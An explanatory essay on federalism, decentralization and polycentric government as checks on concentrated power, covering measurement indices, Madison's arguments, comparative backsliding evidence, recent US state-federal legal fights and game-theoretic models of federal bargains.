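# Federalism and Polycentric Governance as Checks on Concentrated Power

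## What federal, decentralized and polycentric government mean

Under federalism, a national government and regional governments rule the same people, and each has some powers that the other cannot lawfully remove. The United States, Germany and India are federations, unlike France and Israel. Authority can also be spread in other ways. A national parliament may hand the schools over to town councils, sovereign states may pool their trade policy, and a city, a county and a water board may all share in governing the same street. Political writers since at least Montesquieu, in the eighteenth century, have hoped that spreading authority in such ways makes it harder to abuse. Whether it does depends a good deal on the arrangement, and people use the names for these arrangements loosely.

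The basic unit is the center of authority, a body that can make and enforce decisions in some field without another body's permission. A town council that needs a minister's approval to set parking charges is not a center of authority. Da Silva (2023), in *Federalism as an institutional doctrine*, bases federalism on much the same idea. A federal country has at least two bodies that each have the final say over at least one subject, and no other body may replace their decisions or fine them for making them.

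### Two tests

Most arrangements of government can be classified by who can lawfully take back a government's powers, and by whether the borders and tasks of different bodies overlap or every place has exactly one government at each level.

A unitary state is a hierarchy, meaning that one center, the national government, can overrule all the others. If it delegates a great deal, the state is a decentralized unitary state, but the national legislature can typically revoke the delegation at will (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Federalism*, 2003). The economist Peter Aranson (1990), in *Federalism*, called this "contingent decentralization" and compared it to a private firm, whose head office decides how much to leave to the branches and can change its mind. In a federation, a constitution divides power between two levels of government, and neither level can change the division alone.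 In a confederation, the member governments have more power than the common body. They may usually leave and can veto much of what it does, and its decisions bind them but do not directly bind their citizens. The American states formed a confederation before the constitution of 1787.

A country can be federal at one level and unitary at another. The United States is a federation of fifty states, each of which is unitary. The states hold their powers under the federal constitution, but cities and counties hold theirs only as long as their state allows, and the state sometimes even redraws their boundaries.

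A polycentric arrangement has many centers of decision-making that are formally independent, overlap, and take account of one another under shared rules. The American political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom developed the theory. Overlap matters most in this kind of arrangement. An American suburb, for example, may have a city police force, a county sheriff, a school district with its own borders, and a water district that covers parts of three towns. The state legislature could probably abolish the water district, so formal independence is often a matter of degree.

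| Arrangement | Who can lawfully take a power back | Borders and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unitary, centralized | The national government never gave it away | One chain of offices |
| Unitary, decentralized | The national legislature, by ordinary law | Usually nested |
| Federation | Neither level alone | Usually nested, with many shared tasks |
| Confederation | The members, by veto or by leaving | Members keep their own borders and most tasks |
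| Polycentric | No single center for all the powers | Overlapping |

The separation of powers differs from federalism in that it divides the work of one government among a legislature, an executive and courts. These branches check one another, but they form a single center of authority because they mostly cannot act alone. A legislature, for example, needs officials to enforce its laws and judges to apply them. A unitary state can separate its branches sharply, while a federation can let them overlap, as in Canada, where the cabinet sits in the parliament it leads. Some upper chambers combine federalism with the separation of powers. Germany's state governments appoint the members of the Bundesrat, the second chamber, and so have a share in making national law.

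Decentralization is political when local voters, rather than a ministry, choose local leaders. It is fiscal when local governments raise or spend money, and administrative when they run services and make related decisions, such as whom to hire. The article *Decentralization* tested this three-part division on 1996 data from 68 countries using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which measurements move together, and the results fit it.

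A central government can grant one form without the others, and it seldom gives up control completely. Rodden's *Comparative Federalism and Decentralization* (2004) examines who controlled primary schooling, local roads and local police in 43 countries. Central governments very rarely gave up control of any of these, and far more often moved from sole control to joint control with one or more lower levels. Even for federations, the textbook picture of each level handling its own tasks is mostly wrong.

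### Four hard cases

China looks extremely decentralized when measured by public spending. In older figures from UCLG, a world association of local governments, local governments accounted for 80.3% of the country's public spending. The highest share in Rodden's figures for the 1990s is Canada's, at 65%.

China's tax history shows why it is not a federation. From 1980 to 1993, each province collected the taxes in its territory, kept what remained after paying the center an agreed share, and could grant tax breaks that changed the effective rate. In 1994 the central government took back all power to make tax law. *China* (Shair-Rosenfield, Ai, Chan and colleagues, 2021) finds no formal channel through which the provinces could negotiate over such a reform or block it. Hong Kong has its own tax system and far more autonomy than any province, but the National People's Congress in Beijing has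 the final word on amending the law that grants this autonomy, and Hong Kong can delay an amendment but not veto it.

India is a federation with an unusually strong center. Its constitution lists subjects that belong to the states, including police and local government, and the national parliament can change the lists only if at least half of the state legislatures agree. The states themselves are less secure than their powers, because parliament can redraw them without their consent. In 1956 it reduced their number from twenty-seven to fourteen.

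India's central government can also suspend a state's government and run the state itself, a measure called President's Rule. The country profile *India* (2021) counts more than 120 uses up to 2018, many of them for partisan reasons. There were 47 in the 1970s and 11 from 2010 to 2018. In 1994, the Supreme Court ruled that the central government must document its case and that judges may review it, and the court has since reinstated several dismissed state governments. These limits did not protect Jammu and Kashmir, which had its own constitution and wider powers than any other state. In August 2019, when the state had been under direct central rule for over a year, the central government ended its special status and parliament split it into two territories with less autonomy.

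Switzerland is hard to classify mainly because it still calls itself a confederation, which it was until 1847. Now a majority of voters together with a majority of cantons, the member states, can amend the constitution, and no single canton can block the change or leave on its own authority. That makes Switzerland a federation, and its cantons have substantial revenue of their own. Rodden sets Switzerland, the United States and Canada apart for the freedom their lower governments have to tax.

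The European Union does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Member states can leave, as Britain did in 2020, and treaty changes require every member's consent, so the Union is a confederation when it comes to taking powers back. Rodden places its Council of Ministers, where delegates of the national governments vote, at the confederal end of a scale of legislatures. But voters elect the European Parliament directly, and much European law binds citizens without further action by their states, which is typical of a federation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Union a "hybrid". The Union also comes closest of the four to the polycentric pattern of overlapping jurisdictions. Denmark is a member but does not use the euro, while Norway and Switzerland are outside the Union but belong to the Schengen area, where travelers cross borders without routine passport checks.

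### Measuring dispersion

To test across many countries whether dispersed authority reduces corruption, researchers need a numerical measure of dispersion. The easiest to get is the share of public spending that passes through regional and local governments. Rodden's averages for the 1990s show how misleading that measure can be.

| Country | Regional and local share of public spending | Share of all government revenue they raised themselves | Share of all tax revenue for which they set both rate and base |
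|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 55% | 45% | 11.3% |
| Denmark | 54% | 32% | 0% |
| United States | 53% | 39% | 17.7% |
| India | 49% | 34% | no figure |
| Nigeria | 48% | 9% | no figure |
| Germany | 45% | 13% | 0.02% |

Measured by spending, Denmark is slightly more decentralized than the United States, though the Danish government tightly regulates almost everything about local finance. Nigeria ranks as more decentralized than Germany, even though for most of that decade it was a military dictatorship whose states were little more than administrative units of the central government. The same measure understates decentralization in Belgium, whose language communities are among the strongest regional governments anywhere. The International Monetary Fund, which publishes the standard data, counts these communities as central government, so Belgium appears as the most centralized country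 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

Counting tiers of government is also a poor way to measure how dispersed power is. China has provinces, prefectures, counties, townships and villages, while Switzerland has only cantons, communes and, in some places, districts in between, so a count would rank China as more dispersed. Sorting countries into federal and non-federal is closer to the legal question, but it groups Luxembourg with Spain, whose regions have more authority than those of several federations.

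The most careful attempt to do better is the Regional Authority Index, which the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks built with colleagues. *Regional Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2021) covers 96 countries annually from 1950 to 2018. The index scores each region on self-rule, meaning its authority over its own residents, and on shared rule, meaning its part in governing the whole country. *Measuring Federalism and Decentralisation* (Schakel, 2019) explains the scoring. Self-rule and shared rule have five items each. The self-rule items include the range of policies a region handles and its power to borrow, and the shared-rule items include its say over national laws and constitutional changes. On taxes, a region that can set only the rate of a minor tax gets 1 point, and a region that sets the base and rate of a major one gets 4. The maximum total score is 30.

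It is useful to distinguish self-rule from shared rule. Between 1950 and 2010, the average self-rule score of non-federal countries doubled from 4.1 to 8.2, but their shared-rule score stayed at about 1. Federations averaged 7.6 for shared rule in 2010. Schakel argues that federations are now distinguished less by their regions' capacity to govern themselves than by the regions' part in governing the country. China fits this pattern well, as its provinces scored 7 for self-rule in 2018 but 0.5 for shared rule.

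The index has gaps too, which Hooghe, Marks and their team describe in *Transparency in Measurement* (2016). It counts only formal legal authority, so it leaves out political parties, even though the party holds much of the real control in China. It also leaves out any tier whose units average fewer than 150,000 people, which excludes the town councils that do so much of the spending in Scandinavia. A World Bank literature review, *How to Measure Decentralization* (2024), still rates measures of this type as the most comprehensive and objective available, and that seems fair.

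Economists have argued for decades over whether decentralization makes government smaller, and a study's answer can depend on how it measures decentralization. According to *Transparency in Measurement*, whether a study used the federal/non-federal split or the spending data helps predict its conclusion.

### Four abuses and a fair comparison

"Abuse of power" covers at least four different things:

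- Seizure of power by a national ruler. In 1992 President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed the congress and ruled by decree.
- Oppression inside a smaller unit. From the 1890s, state governments in the American South kept most of their Black citizens from voting.
- Corruption. A mayor gives a road contract to the firm that paid for the mayor's holiday.
- Harm to outsiders. If Ohio alone decides how much smoke its industry may emit, the states downwind will breathe too much of it, to take an example from Aranson.

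An arrangement that curbs one concentration of power can make another worse. James Madison, defending the proposed American constitution, argued that state governments would be able to resist a national usurper. States need their own officials, money and some armed force to do that, and a governor can use all of these against the state's residents.

A fair comparison also sets a healthy federation against a unitary state that has safeguards of its own. A national auditor can inspect a town's books, a national court can strike down a provincial rule, and voters who dislike the result know whom to vote out. Rodden warns that politicians can shift blame more easily when several levels of government share a task. Both arrangements are imperfect, so one has to judge for each abuse which of them does less badly.

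The article *Federalism as Compared to What?* argues that American scholars rarely compare federations with anything else and that they credit federalism with benefits that come from decentralization, which a unitary state can have too. It adds that unitary states generally have better economic and social outcomes. The first two points are a useful corrective. The last is harder to interpret, because countries such as India and Belgium became federal partly to hold together populations divided by language or religion, and those divisions would make them harder to govern under any constitution.

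## State governments as a restraint on a national ruler

The best-known argument that regional governments can stop a national ruler comes from *Federalist No. 46*, a newspaper essay Madison published in January 1788 to reassure critics of the proposed American constitution. They feared that the new federal government would absorb the states. Madison replied that the states would win if it tried. People still disagree about his conclusion, mostly because they disagree about which of his premises remain true.

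### Madison's argument

Madison thought the states could resist the federal government. If a federal measure was unpopular in a state, its residents could refuse to cooperate with federal officers, its governor could express disapproval, and its legislature could pass laws to obstruct it. In a large state these would be "very serious impediments", and several neighboring states acting together could make the measure too difficult to be worth enforcing. As a last resort, the states could use force. Madison estimated that no country could keep more than one person in a hundred under arms, so the federal government would have at most 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers, against a militia of nearly half a million men whose officers the states had appointed.

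The states would also have a motive to resist a national ruler. Madison expected people to feel closer to their state than to the national government, because the state would employ more of them and their friends and relatives and handle more of their everyday affairs. He expected even members of Congress to side with their home states and have little wish to strip them of power.

Finally, the states would act together. If the central government encroached on the states by taking powers that belonged to them, it would alarm all of them at once. They would write to one another, agree on a plan and, if necessary, fight as they had fought Britain, with thirteen sets of state representatives opposing the one national set.

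*Federalist No. 51* adds that Americans would have a "double security" because the branches within each government would check one another, and the federal and state governments would check each other. Madison meant the two protections to work together, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which of them restrained a ruler.

Madison's comparison of federal and state troop numbers no longer holds. The federal government's standing forces far outnumber the National Guard, the successor to the state militias, and the president can take command of the Guard in some circumstances. States also depend on federal money for schools, health care and roads, so Washington can hurt them without using force. States can still resist much more effectively by refusing to cooperate, because federal agencies rely on state and local police. States also run national elections, and their control over them mattered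 a great deal in 2020.

Madison's premise about motives is weaker. He wrote before modern parties existed and expected state politicians to put their state first. According to Protect Democracy's *How Did We Get Here* (2023), the two American parties have become coordinated national teams that pursue national ambitions through state governments. A governor from the president's party may therefore help with an encroachment instead of resisting it. But party loyalty gives opposition governors a stronger motive to resist than Madison imagined, because their voters want them to stop the president. Madison expected every state to resist, whereas Americans today can expect resistance from perhaps half the states, with recent elections determining which ones.

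Party divisions also weaken Madison's premise that the states would share a common purpose. He assumed that an encroachment would threaten every state alike, but a president can single out states governed by the other party when cutting off money or sending troops. The remaining states have little reason to object and may even gain. States that do object still have to agree on when and how to retaliate, which is hard.

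### The record of 105 democracies

If Madison was right, federations should lose their democracies to elected rulers less often than unitary states do. Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak (2024), in *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, tested this on the world's democracies from 1974 to 2021, using ratings from V-Dem, a research project that scores countries on several aspects of democracy. The study included every country that had scored at least 0.5 on the index of free and fair elections for eight years in a row, which gave 105 democracies, 18 of them federal.

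A country counted as backsliding if it fell significantly from its earlier peak on a broader V-Dem index, which also covers judicial independence and checks on the executive. At least two other democracy ratings had to confirm the decline. A backsliding country counted as having collapsed into autocracy if its score for elections then dropped below 0.5.

| | Federal democracies | Unitary democracies |
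|---|---|---|
| Countries | 18 | 87 |
| Experienced backsliding | 4 (22%) | 17 (20%) |
| Share of backsliders that became autocracies | 50% | 53% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Backsliding was somewhat deeper and faster in the federations, but those differences were not significant either. The researchers also replaced the simple split between federal and unitary countries with the Regional Authority Index, and still found no relationship.

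These results show that federalism doesn't reliably protect a democracy, but the sample is too small to rule out that it helps quite a lot. One more backslider among the 18 federations would have made their rate 28%, and one fewer would have made it 17%. By a rough calculation from the counts, the gap between federal and unitary countries has a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 percentage points. The 50% figure for collapse comes from two countries out of four. Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak also warn that the sample is small, and that a yes-or-no label for federalism groups very different systems together.

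### Four federations under pressure

For that reason they also studied the four federal backsliders one by one. They argue that federalism can restrain an aspiring autocrat under two conditions. The states must have real control over things like courts, elections, police and public services. And enough of the states must be governed by opposition parties, or by members of the ruling party who are willing to defy its leader.

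| Country and ruler | What the states controlled | Who governed the states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Donald Trump, 2017–21 | Elections, their own courts, police | Republicans fully controlled 22 of 50 | Stayed democratic |
| Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro, 2019–23 | Police, their own courts, schools, much tax revenue | Allies of Bolsonaro won 13 of 27 governorships | Stayed democratic |
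| Venezuela, Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro, from 1999 | Very little | The opposition won only two governorships in 2004 | Autocracy |
| India, Narendra Modi, from 2014 | Some services and policies, under a dominant center | Modi's party and its partners governed 21 of 29 by 2018 | Autocracy by 2019, though experts dispute this |

In the United States, Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election tested whether state governments could restrain a president. The 22 states under full Republican control had 219 of the 270 electoral votes needed to win, so they could not have given Trump the presidency on their own. Some Republicans also refused to help him. The most famous was Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state, whom Trump pressed to "find" 11,780 votes. Trump and his allies also filed 62 lawsuits, most of them in state courts, and lost 61. Judges with known Republican affiliations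 cast about half of the judicial votes in these cases and rejected Trump's claims nearly two-thirds of the time.

Bolsonaro began with more friendly governors but could not keep their support. The governor of São Paulo became a rival, the governor of Rio de Janeiro broke with him over the pandemic, and most governors imposed health restrictions that he opposed. Brazil's governors command the military police, which keeps public order. Many of its members sympathized with Bolsonaro, and 25 of the 27 governors signed a statement in 2021 promising to keep the force within the law.

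Venezuelans had elected their governors only since the reforms of 1989 to 1993. Opposition politicians won some states and used them as bases for presidential campaigns, but the states had almost no money of their own, and the national government controlled the courts, the electoral authority and most of the police. Chávez's majority in the legislature enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32, and before the state and local elections of 2008 the electoral authority disqualified more than 300 opposition candidates. Governors formed an association to defend the states, but differences in oil wealth, industry and geography, a kind of division that Madison left out, made it hard for them to act together.

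India's states had more ways to resist. Several opposition-governed states refused to carry out a citizenship law that discriminated against Muslims. When Modi's government imposed direct rule on two states in 2016, the Supreme Court reversed it both times. But Modi's party and its partners governed five states in 2013 and 21 in 2018, and the remaining states could slow the national government but not stop it.

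The two conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. The United States and Brazil met both conditions and Venezuela and India met neither, so the comparison can't show whether strong states or independent governors would be enough alone. An oil boom from 2003 and an opposition that many voters had stopped trusting may also have helped Chávez. If India still counts as a democracy, as some specialists think, the rate of collapse among federal backsliders falls from 50% to 25%.

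Brazil is an awkward case for the theory. A national electoral court runs its elections, not the states. That court and the national supreme court did the most to defend the 2022 result, while the army declined to intervene. Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak acknowledge this, but argue that Bolsonaro could not capture the courts because he never had a disciplined majority in Congress, and that he lacked one because Brazilian parties have strong local roots. That may be right, but it depends on how parties work in Congress rather than on governors resisting a president.

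### Whether resistance survives punishment

The legal scholar James Gardner (2026) thinks an autocrat usually wins a conflict with state governments. In *Can Federalism Protect Subnational Liberal Democracy from Central Authoritarianism?*, he accepts that states often resist, but he thinks authoritarian centers tend to punish and suppress the resistance, and the conflict escalates. He expects most such countries to end up with some form of competitive authoritarianism, in which elections continue but the ruler has made them unfair. He thinks this is equally likely in federal and unitary countries.

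Gardner set out the mechanism in an earlier essay, Eurac Research's *Can federalism protect subnational units from national authoritarianism?*, written before Trump's second term. In a democratic federation, states influence the center through an upper chamber, independent federal courts, opposition parties and a free press. A full autocracy has none of these, so states can only refuse cooperation, defy orders or secede, all of which are more dangerous when nothing restrains the center from using violence. His modern example is Hong Kong, whose fate he calls "slow strangulation". His older examples are empires such as Rome and Persia, which let conquered provinces govern themselves in matters the emperor did not care about. He guessed that a more focused leader than Trump had been could subdue California and New York fairly quickly.

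City governments have already been punished in this way. In June 2025 Budapest held the largest Pride parade in its history, in defiance of a new national ban on such events. IGCC's *Power of the Purse* reports that the city's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, faced criminal charges over the parade by February 2026.

Landau, Wiseman and Wiseman (2020), in *Federalism for the Worst Case*, are more hopeful, at least about the United States. They point to often overlooked features of American federalism, above all that the federal government has no lawful way to remove state officials, even during an emergency. By contrast, India's central government can suspend a state government, and a Hungarian mayor can face a national prosecutor. They accept that American federalism has drawbacks but argue that its protection against tyranny is a substantial benefit to weigh against them.

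The two sides disagree less than it seems because they are mostly describing different stages. Gardner is most pessimistic when writing about a central government that has already captured the courts and the press, while Landau and his coauthors want to keep it from getting that far. In an interview with the Kurdish magazine Gulan, Gardner said that federalism might delay authoritarianism but would not stop it in the end. That delay could matter a great deal if a real election takes place in the meantime.

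### The rules against commandeering and coercion

*Commandeering, Coercion, and Executive Power* (Bulman-Pozen, 2026) explains two legal protections for American states that bear directly on this dispute, and why they have lately become less useful.

Under the rule against commandeering, Congress cannot make a state legislature pass or repeal a law, and the president cannot make state police enforce federal rules. The Supreme Court first clearly recognized the rule in 1992, when it struck down a requirement that states adopt particular legislation. Five years later it applied the rule to state executives and struck down a law that made local police run background checks on gun buyers. Congress can still regulate private people directly, and it can bind states through laws that treat them the same as private actors.

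Immigration enforcement is one example of the rule in practice. Federal agents have long relied on local police to find and hold people for deportation. California passed a law limiting this help, the first Trump administration challenged it, and a federal appeals court sided with California. The federal government could still enforce immigration law in the state, but it had to use its own agents.

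The federal government could get around that rule by threatening to withhold money, so the Court has also limited the conditions that can come with federal funds. A condition must be clear enough for states to know what they are agreeing to, and it must relate to the program it is attached to. It must not push a state into violating the constitution or be coercive. The Court first found coercion in 2012, in a law under which states that refused to expand Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, could lose their existing Medicaid funding as well as the new money.

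Both rules protect a state when the federal government seeks something from it, but as Bulman-Pozen points out, they do little when the federal government bypasses the states. A state can keep its own police out of immigration raids, but it has no right to stop federal agents from conducting them, and the second Trump administration has greatly enlarged the federal immigration force. The rule against coercion limits what the federal government may demand in exchange for a grant, but does not oblige it to offer one. Under this doctrine, a president who cancels a program outright is not coercing anyone.

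States have therefore turned instead to arguments about the separation of powers, which are not specific to states. Congress created most of the canceled programs and controls federal spending, so a state can argue that the president broke a statute or took a power that belongs to Congress.

### Money, troops and elections since January 2025

Trump's return to office in January 2025 was a harder test of both views than the 2020 election. Gardner's prediction of punishment came true almost literally in federal funding. According to Bulman-Pozen, the Department of Energy admitted in July 2026 that it had chosen hundreds of clean-energy grants to cancel "based solely" on the political leanings of the states receiving them, all of which were Democratic.

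Courts have often ruled against such measures. They rejected an attempt to make all transportation funding depend on help with immigration enforcement. On July 17, 2026, a federal court ruled in favor of 24 states, finding that the administration had unlawfully canceled billions of dollars for schools, health programs and research. Days later, 25 states sued the federal disaster agency for requiring states to enforce immigration law and redesign their elections in order to receive preparedness money. About half of the states sued in each case, which falls far short of the general alarm that Madison expected.

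The dispute over troops is the closest to what Madison had in mind. Federal law lets the president call a state's National Guard into federal service in an invasion or rebellion, or when the president cannot enforce the law "with the regular forces". Trump used this power in Los Angeles in June 2025 in response to protests against immigration raids, over the objections of California's governor, Gavin Newsom. In October he deployed 300 Guard members to the Chicago area.

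Illinois and the city of Chicago sued, and a federal judge blocked the National Guard deployment on October 9, 2025. Howe reports in *Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to deploy National Guard in Illinois* that the case came to depend on the meaning of "regular forces." The Court held on December 23, over three dissents, that the term probably means the military and not civilian officers. The president could therefore call up the Guard under this statute only if he had the authority to enforce the law with the military but was unable to enforce it that way, and the government had not shown any such authority in Illinois. According to the ABA Journal, Illinois had sued to protect its sovereignty and its control of local policing. The argument about "regular forces" came from a brief by Marty Lederman, a law professor, rather than from the state or the city.

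California's case moved more slowly. A district court ruled against Trump almost at once, but the federal appeals court for the western states suspended that ruling, and the troops stayed. The deployment ended only after the Illinois decision. On October 23, 2026, after California had waited sixteen months, the appeals court held that the takeover of the California Guard was likely illegal. The vote was two to one, with a Trump appointee in the majority, according to a San Francisco Chronicle post (2026). In *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, Somin (2026) notes that the decision had little immediate effect but expects it to matter in later cases, because it gives the president only limited deference and defines "rebellion" narrowly.

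Texas sided with the president in the Illinois dispute when its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, agreed to let Trump use Texas Guard members there. As the state's attorney general during Barack Obama's presidency, Abbott had described his job by saying, "I go to the office. I sue the federal government," according to *The 31 races that could shift the legal fight against Trump* (Lotz, 2026).

Resistance drew more support from Republicans when it concerned elections. After an executive order by Trump in March 2026, the Postal Service made a rule that it would deliver mail ballots only if states handed over lists of voters and put specific barcodes on the envelopes. Two federal judges blocked the rule, and on September 14 the Supreme Court left it blocked for the November elections, with two justices dissenting. NPR's *The Supreme Court rejects Trump's mail voting restrictions for this year's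 midterms* (2026) reports that several Republican state election officials had signed a legal brief that warned of mistakes and delays. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the outcome on narrow grounds, writing that the Postal Service might well have the authority to make such a rule but that states had too little time to carry it out before the vote.

The Justice Department also sued states that would not give it their voter files. In Democracy Docket's *Trump's losing streak on elections is historic and dangerous*, Marc Elias, a lawyer on the opposing side, counted 25 consecutive losses for the department in these cases by late September. Trump had appointed at least eight of the judges in his first term. In October, the administration sued California after demanding that the state separate more than 20,000 alleged noncitizens from its voting rolls within 48 hours, according to *Cases*,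 the Progressive State Leaders Committee's list of state lawsuits.

The Progressive State Leaders Committee, an advocacy group that supports these suits, counted 136 state cases against the administration by early September 2026, with 71 wins in 87 rulings. By late October there were close to 150 cases. The 82% win rate is impressive, even though the group is partisan and its count doesn't measure how much each case mattered.

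### How much the courts did and how much the states did

Federal courts blocked most of the actions that were stopped on money and troops, and the states contributed mainly by suing. Federal judges are part of the national government, so in Madison's terms this was largely the separation of powers. Parties other than states could have brought some of the same cases. Chicago sued alongside Illinois, and the League of Women Voters of Massachusetts, a private group, was among those challenging the Postal Service. Courts in a unitary country might have issued similar rulings if they were independent and a few cities were willing to sue.

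States make unusually good plaintiffs. A state that loses a billion-dollar grant can easily show a court that it was harmed. It has a permanent legal staff and can share the work with other states. James Tierney, a former attorney general of Maine, told Lotz that attorneys general who agree can work "as a single law firm". A state is also harder to intimidate than a university or a charity. In June 2025, Trump called for Newsom's arrest, according to a statement from the governor's office, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026). Newsom remained governor and sued, as Landau and his coauthors would have predicted.

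The states themselves did the most to restrain the president where they could simply refuse to cooperate. They held the voter files, so the Justice Department had to persuade a judge before it could get them. Local police who stay out of immigration raids make those raids slower and more expensive from the first day. Delay helps the state in these disputes, but it helps the president when a state has to sue to undo something, as California did over the National Guard. This is a good reason for states to keep direct control of elections and police, even where courts are reliable.

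So far the record supports the hopeful view more than Gardner's, but it does not test his main claim. The administration punished opposing states, as he would expect, and they kept suing. They could do so because federal judges, including some the president had appointed, still ruled against him, and because the Guard deployments ended after the Supreme Court's decision. Gardner's argument is about what happens once courts like these are gone. His remark to Gulan that political actors, not courts, keep the balance in a federation fits the fight over voter files fairly well but fits the fights over money and troops poorly.

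Whether a state resists still depends mostly on which party holds its offices. Republican attorneys general helped block President Biden's student loan plan and now mostly support the Trump administration in court. When a Democrat took over as Virginia's attorney general in January 2026, he immediately reviewed which lawsuits the state should join or leave. In the November elections, Democrats won the same office from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Iowa and Kansas, according to a Reuters report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Faces New Legal Resistance in Red States* (2026). Some of these states may therefore soon sue the administration they have defended for nearly two years.

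## What keeps a federation from being undone by its center or its members

A state that can defy an overbearing president can usually also refuse to pay its share of the army. Madison worried about such defiance by the states at least as much as about a tyrannical national government. Bednar (1997), in *Federalisms*, quotes his judgment that federations tend "rather to anarchy among the members, than to tyranny in the head." The American political scientist William Riker, whose 1964 book is the starting point for much of the later theory, treated the two dangers together. The center may absorb its members, or the members may free-ride, using what the union provides while others pay for it, until the union fails.

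Reducing the danger from either the center or the members usually increases the danger from the other. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo, 2005) restates Riker's problem as how to give the center enough authority to provide common goods and police the members, but not so much that it usurps everything. The same powers serve both purposes. A center that can call up state militias can defend the country better, but it can also send them against a state that wants to leave. If the states keep the money and the soldiers, they are safe from the center but can stop contributing whenever they like.

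Bednar argues that the failure of federations must involve something besides differences of language or religion, which people often blame. She points out that countries tend to become federal because of such differences, and that French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss manage well enough. In her model, even governments with identical interests are tempted to cheat, because each gives up more by keeping the rules than it gets back from its own effort, although every other government benefits too. If governments could see what the others did, the threat of ending cooperation would be enough to prevent cheating. In practice they mostly see results, and a shortfall in the common budget could come from a cheating state or from a bad harvest.

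### A game between a center and its states

De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in an earlier and longer version of *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, modeled Riker's problem mathematically as a game in which each player does what is best for itself given what the others do. They asked when a federal bargain is self-enforcing, meaning that each party is better off keeping the rules, given how the others would respond if it broke them.

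The paper's model starts without a center. Each state can contribute one unit to a common pot, which is multiplied by some factor, say 1.5, and shared equally. A state that contributes nothing still gets its share, so the states need to threaten that if any of them stops contributing, all will stop forever. By the paper's formula, that threat works between two states if they value next year's benefits at least a third as much as this year's. With thirteen states, the threshold rises to 64%, because a state in a large group loses very little of its own benefit by keeping its unit. Large unions therefore often need a center to catch and punish states that don't contribute.

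With a center, each round has four steps:

1. Each state contributes one unit, shirks by contributing nothing, or leaves the federation.
2. Chance exposes each shirking state with a fixed probability.
3. The center decides how much to spend on public goods for each state, and which states to fine.
4. The players collect their payoffs, and those still in the federation play again.

A state's payoff is the value of its public goods minus its contribution and any fine. The center's payoff is its income minus its spending. Suppose again that a unit of public spending is worth 1.5 units to the state that receives it, and that the center has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning it values a unit of income next round at 0.9 units this round.

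The states police the center with a trigger, a rule set in advance for when they will retaliate. They contribute as long as the center has always returned at least an agreed amount to each of them, and they leave if it ever returns less. If the center fines a state that nobody caught shirking, they all stop contributing.

This arrangement is an equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing course alone, if three conditions hold. First, the fine for shirking multiplied by the chance of getting caught must be at least as large as the contribution. If the center catches one shirker in four, the fine must be at least four units. Second, states must gain from staying, which at these numbers means getting back at least 0.67 of each unit. Third, the center must do at least as well by keeping a share every round as by seizing the whole unit from each state once and getting nothing afterwards.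 The two are worth the same to the center when it returns 0.9 and keeps 0.1, so if the states demanded more than 0.9, it would seize the whole unit.

### Why states need a shared line

Any return between 0.67 and 0.9 can therefore last once everyone expects it. The states would all prefer 0.9, and so would anyone who cares about total welfare, because money the center keeps for itself produces no public goods. But if each state defines a violation differently, the center can pay much less without facing a united response. De Figueiredo and Weingast argue that a constitution solves this by defining violations before play begins. Each state can then expect the others to react when the center commits one.

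A simplified example, which is not de Figueiredo and Weingast's own, shows how much depends on that expectation. The center earns a rent, meaning income it keeps for itself, of 1 each period, and its discount factor is 0.9. The whole stream of rents is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Instead of collecting this period's rent, the center could break the bargain once and seize an amount *s*. If the states are certain to retaliate by ending the bargain, the center gets only *s*, so it keeps the bargain when *s* is at most 10.

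Now suppose the states retaliate only with probability *q*. The center then escapes retaliation with probability 1 − *q* and keeps earning its rents, which are worth 9 from the next period on. Seizing is worth *s* + 9(1 − *q*), and the center holds back only if *s* is at most 1 + 9*q*.

| Chance that the states retaliate | Largest prize the center will leave alone |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 |
| 50% | 5.5 |
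| 10% | 1.9 |
| 0% | 1 |

States can be unlikely to retaliate even if every governor is willing to fight alongside the others. A state that retaliates alone is easy to punish, so a governor who doubts that the others see a violation has good reason to wait. A center can exploit this by encroaching in small steps or by singling out a few states, as the second Trump administration did when it canceled grants to Democratic states.

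The last version of the game adds a cost of leaving. States choose how much power to give the center, and more power makes public goods cheaper to provide but leaving more expensive. If leaving costs a state as much as one round's contribution, the share the center can keep rises from 10% to 19%. This assumes the center collects what the departing state loses, for instance as a payment to avoid a war. If the center would collect nothing, it can still keep only 10%.

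The states that would find it hardest to leave get the worst terms. De Figueiredo and Weingast suggest that small states such as Montana and Rhode Island would subsidize the center more than California and New York would. In practice, the Senate probably counteracts this, because it gives Montana as many votes as California. When the center writes the rules, it makes leaving as hard as it can without driving members away.

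The game's biggest weakness is its reliance on the threat of leaving as punishment. States rarely threaten to leave a country over a canceled grant, and the threat doesn't restrain the central government if nobody believes it. The model works best for unions that are still young or loose enough that leaving is a serious option.

### From the Articles of Confederation to Jackson

The American union under the Articles of Confederation, the agreement in force from 1781 to 1789, was such a case. In terms of the game, the states faced no fine for shirking. Congress could pass a defense bill but could not tax, so it asked the states for money, and many did not pay. Rhode Island kept printing too much currency. Some states put up trade barriers against their neighbors where none had existed under British rule.

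Three times during the 1780s, Federalists, who wanted a stronger union, proposed a national power to tax. Each proposal failed because a single state could block it. Opponents reasonably feared the change because the Articles of Confederation set no limit on such a power, so the choice seemed to be between a center that could not tax and one that could tax without limit. The new constitution gave the center a taxing power but also listed the center's powers, with a senate to represent the states and courts to enforce the rules.

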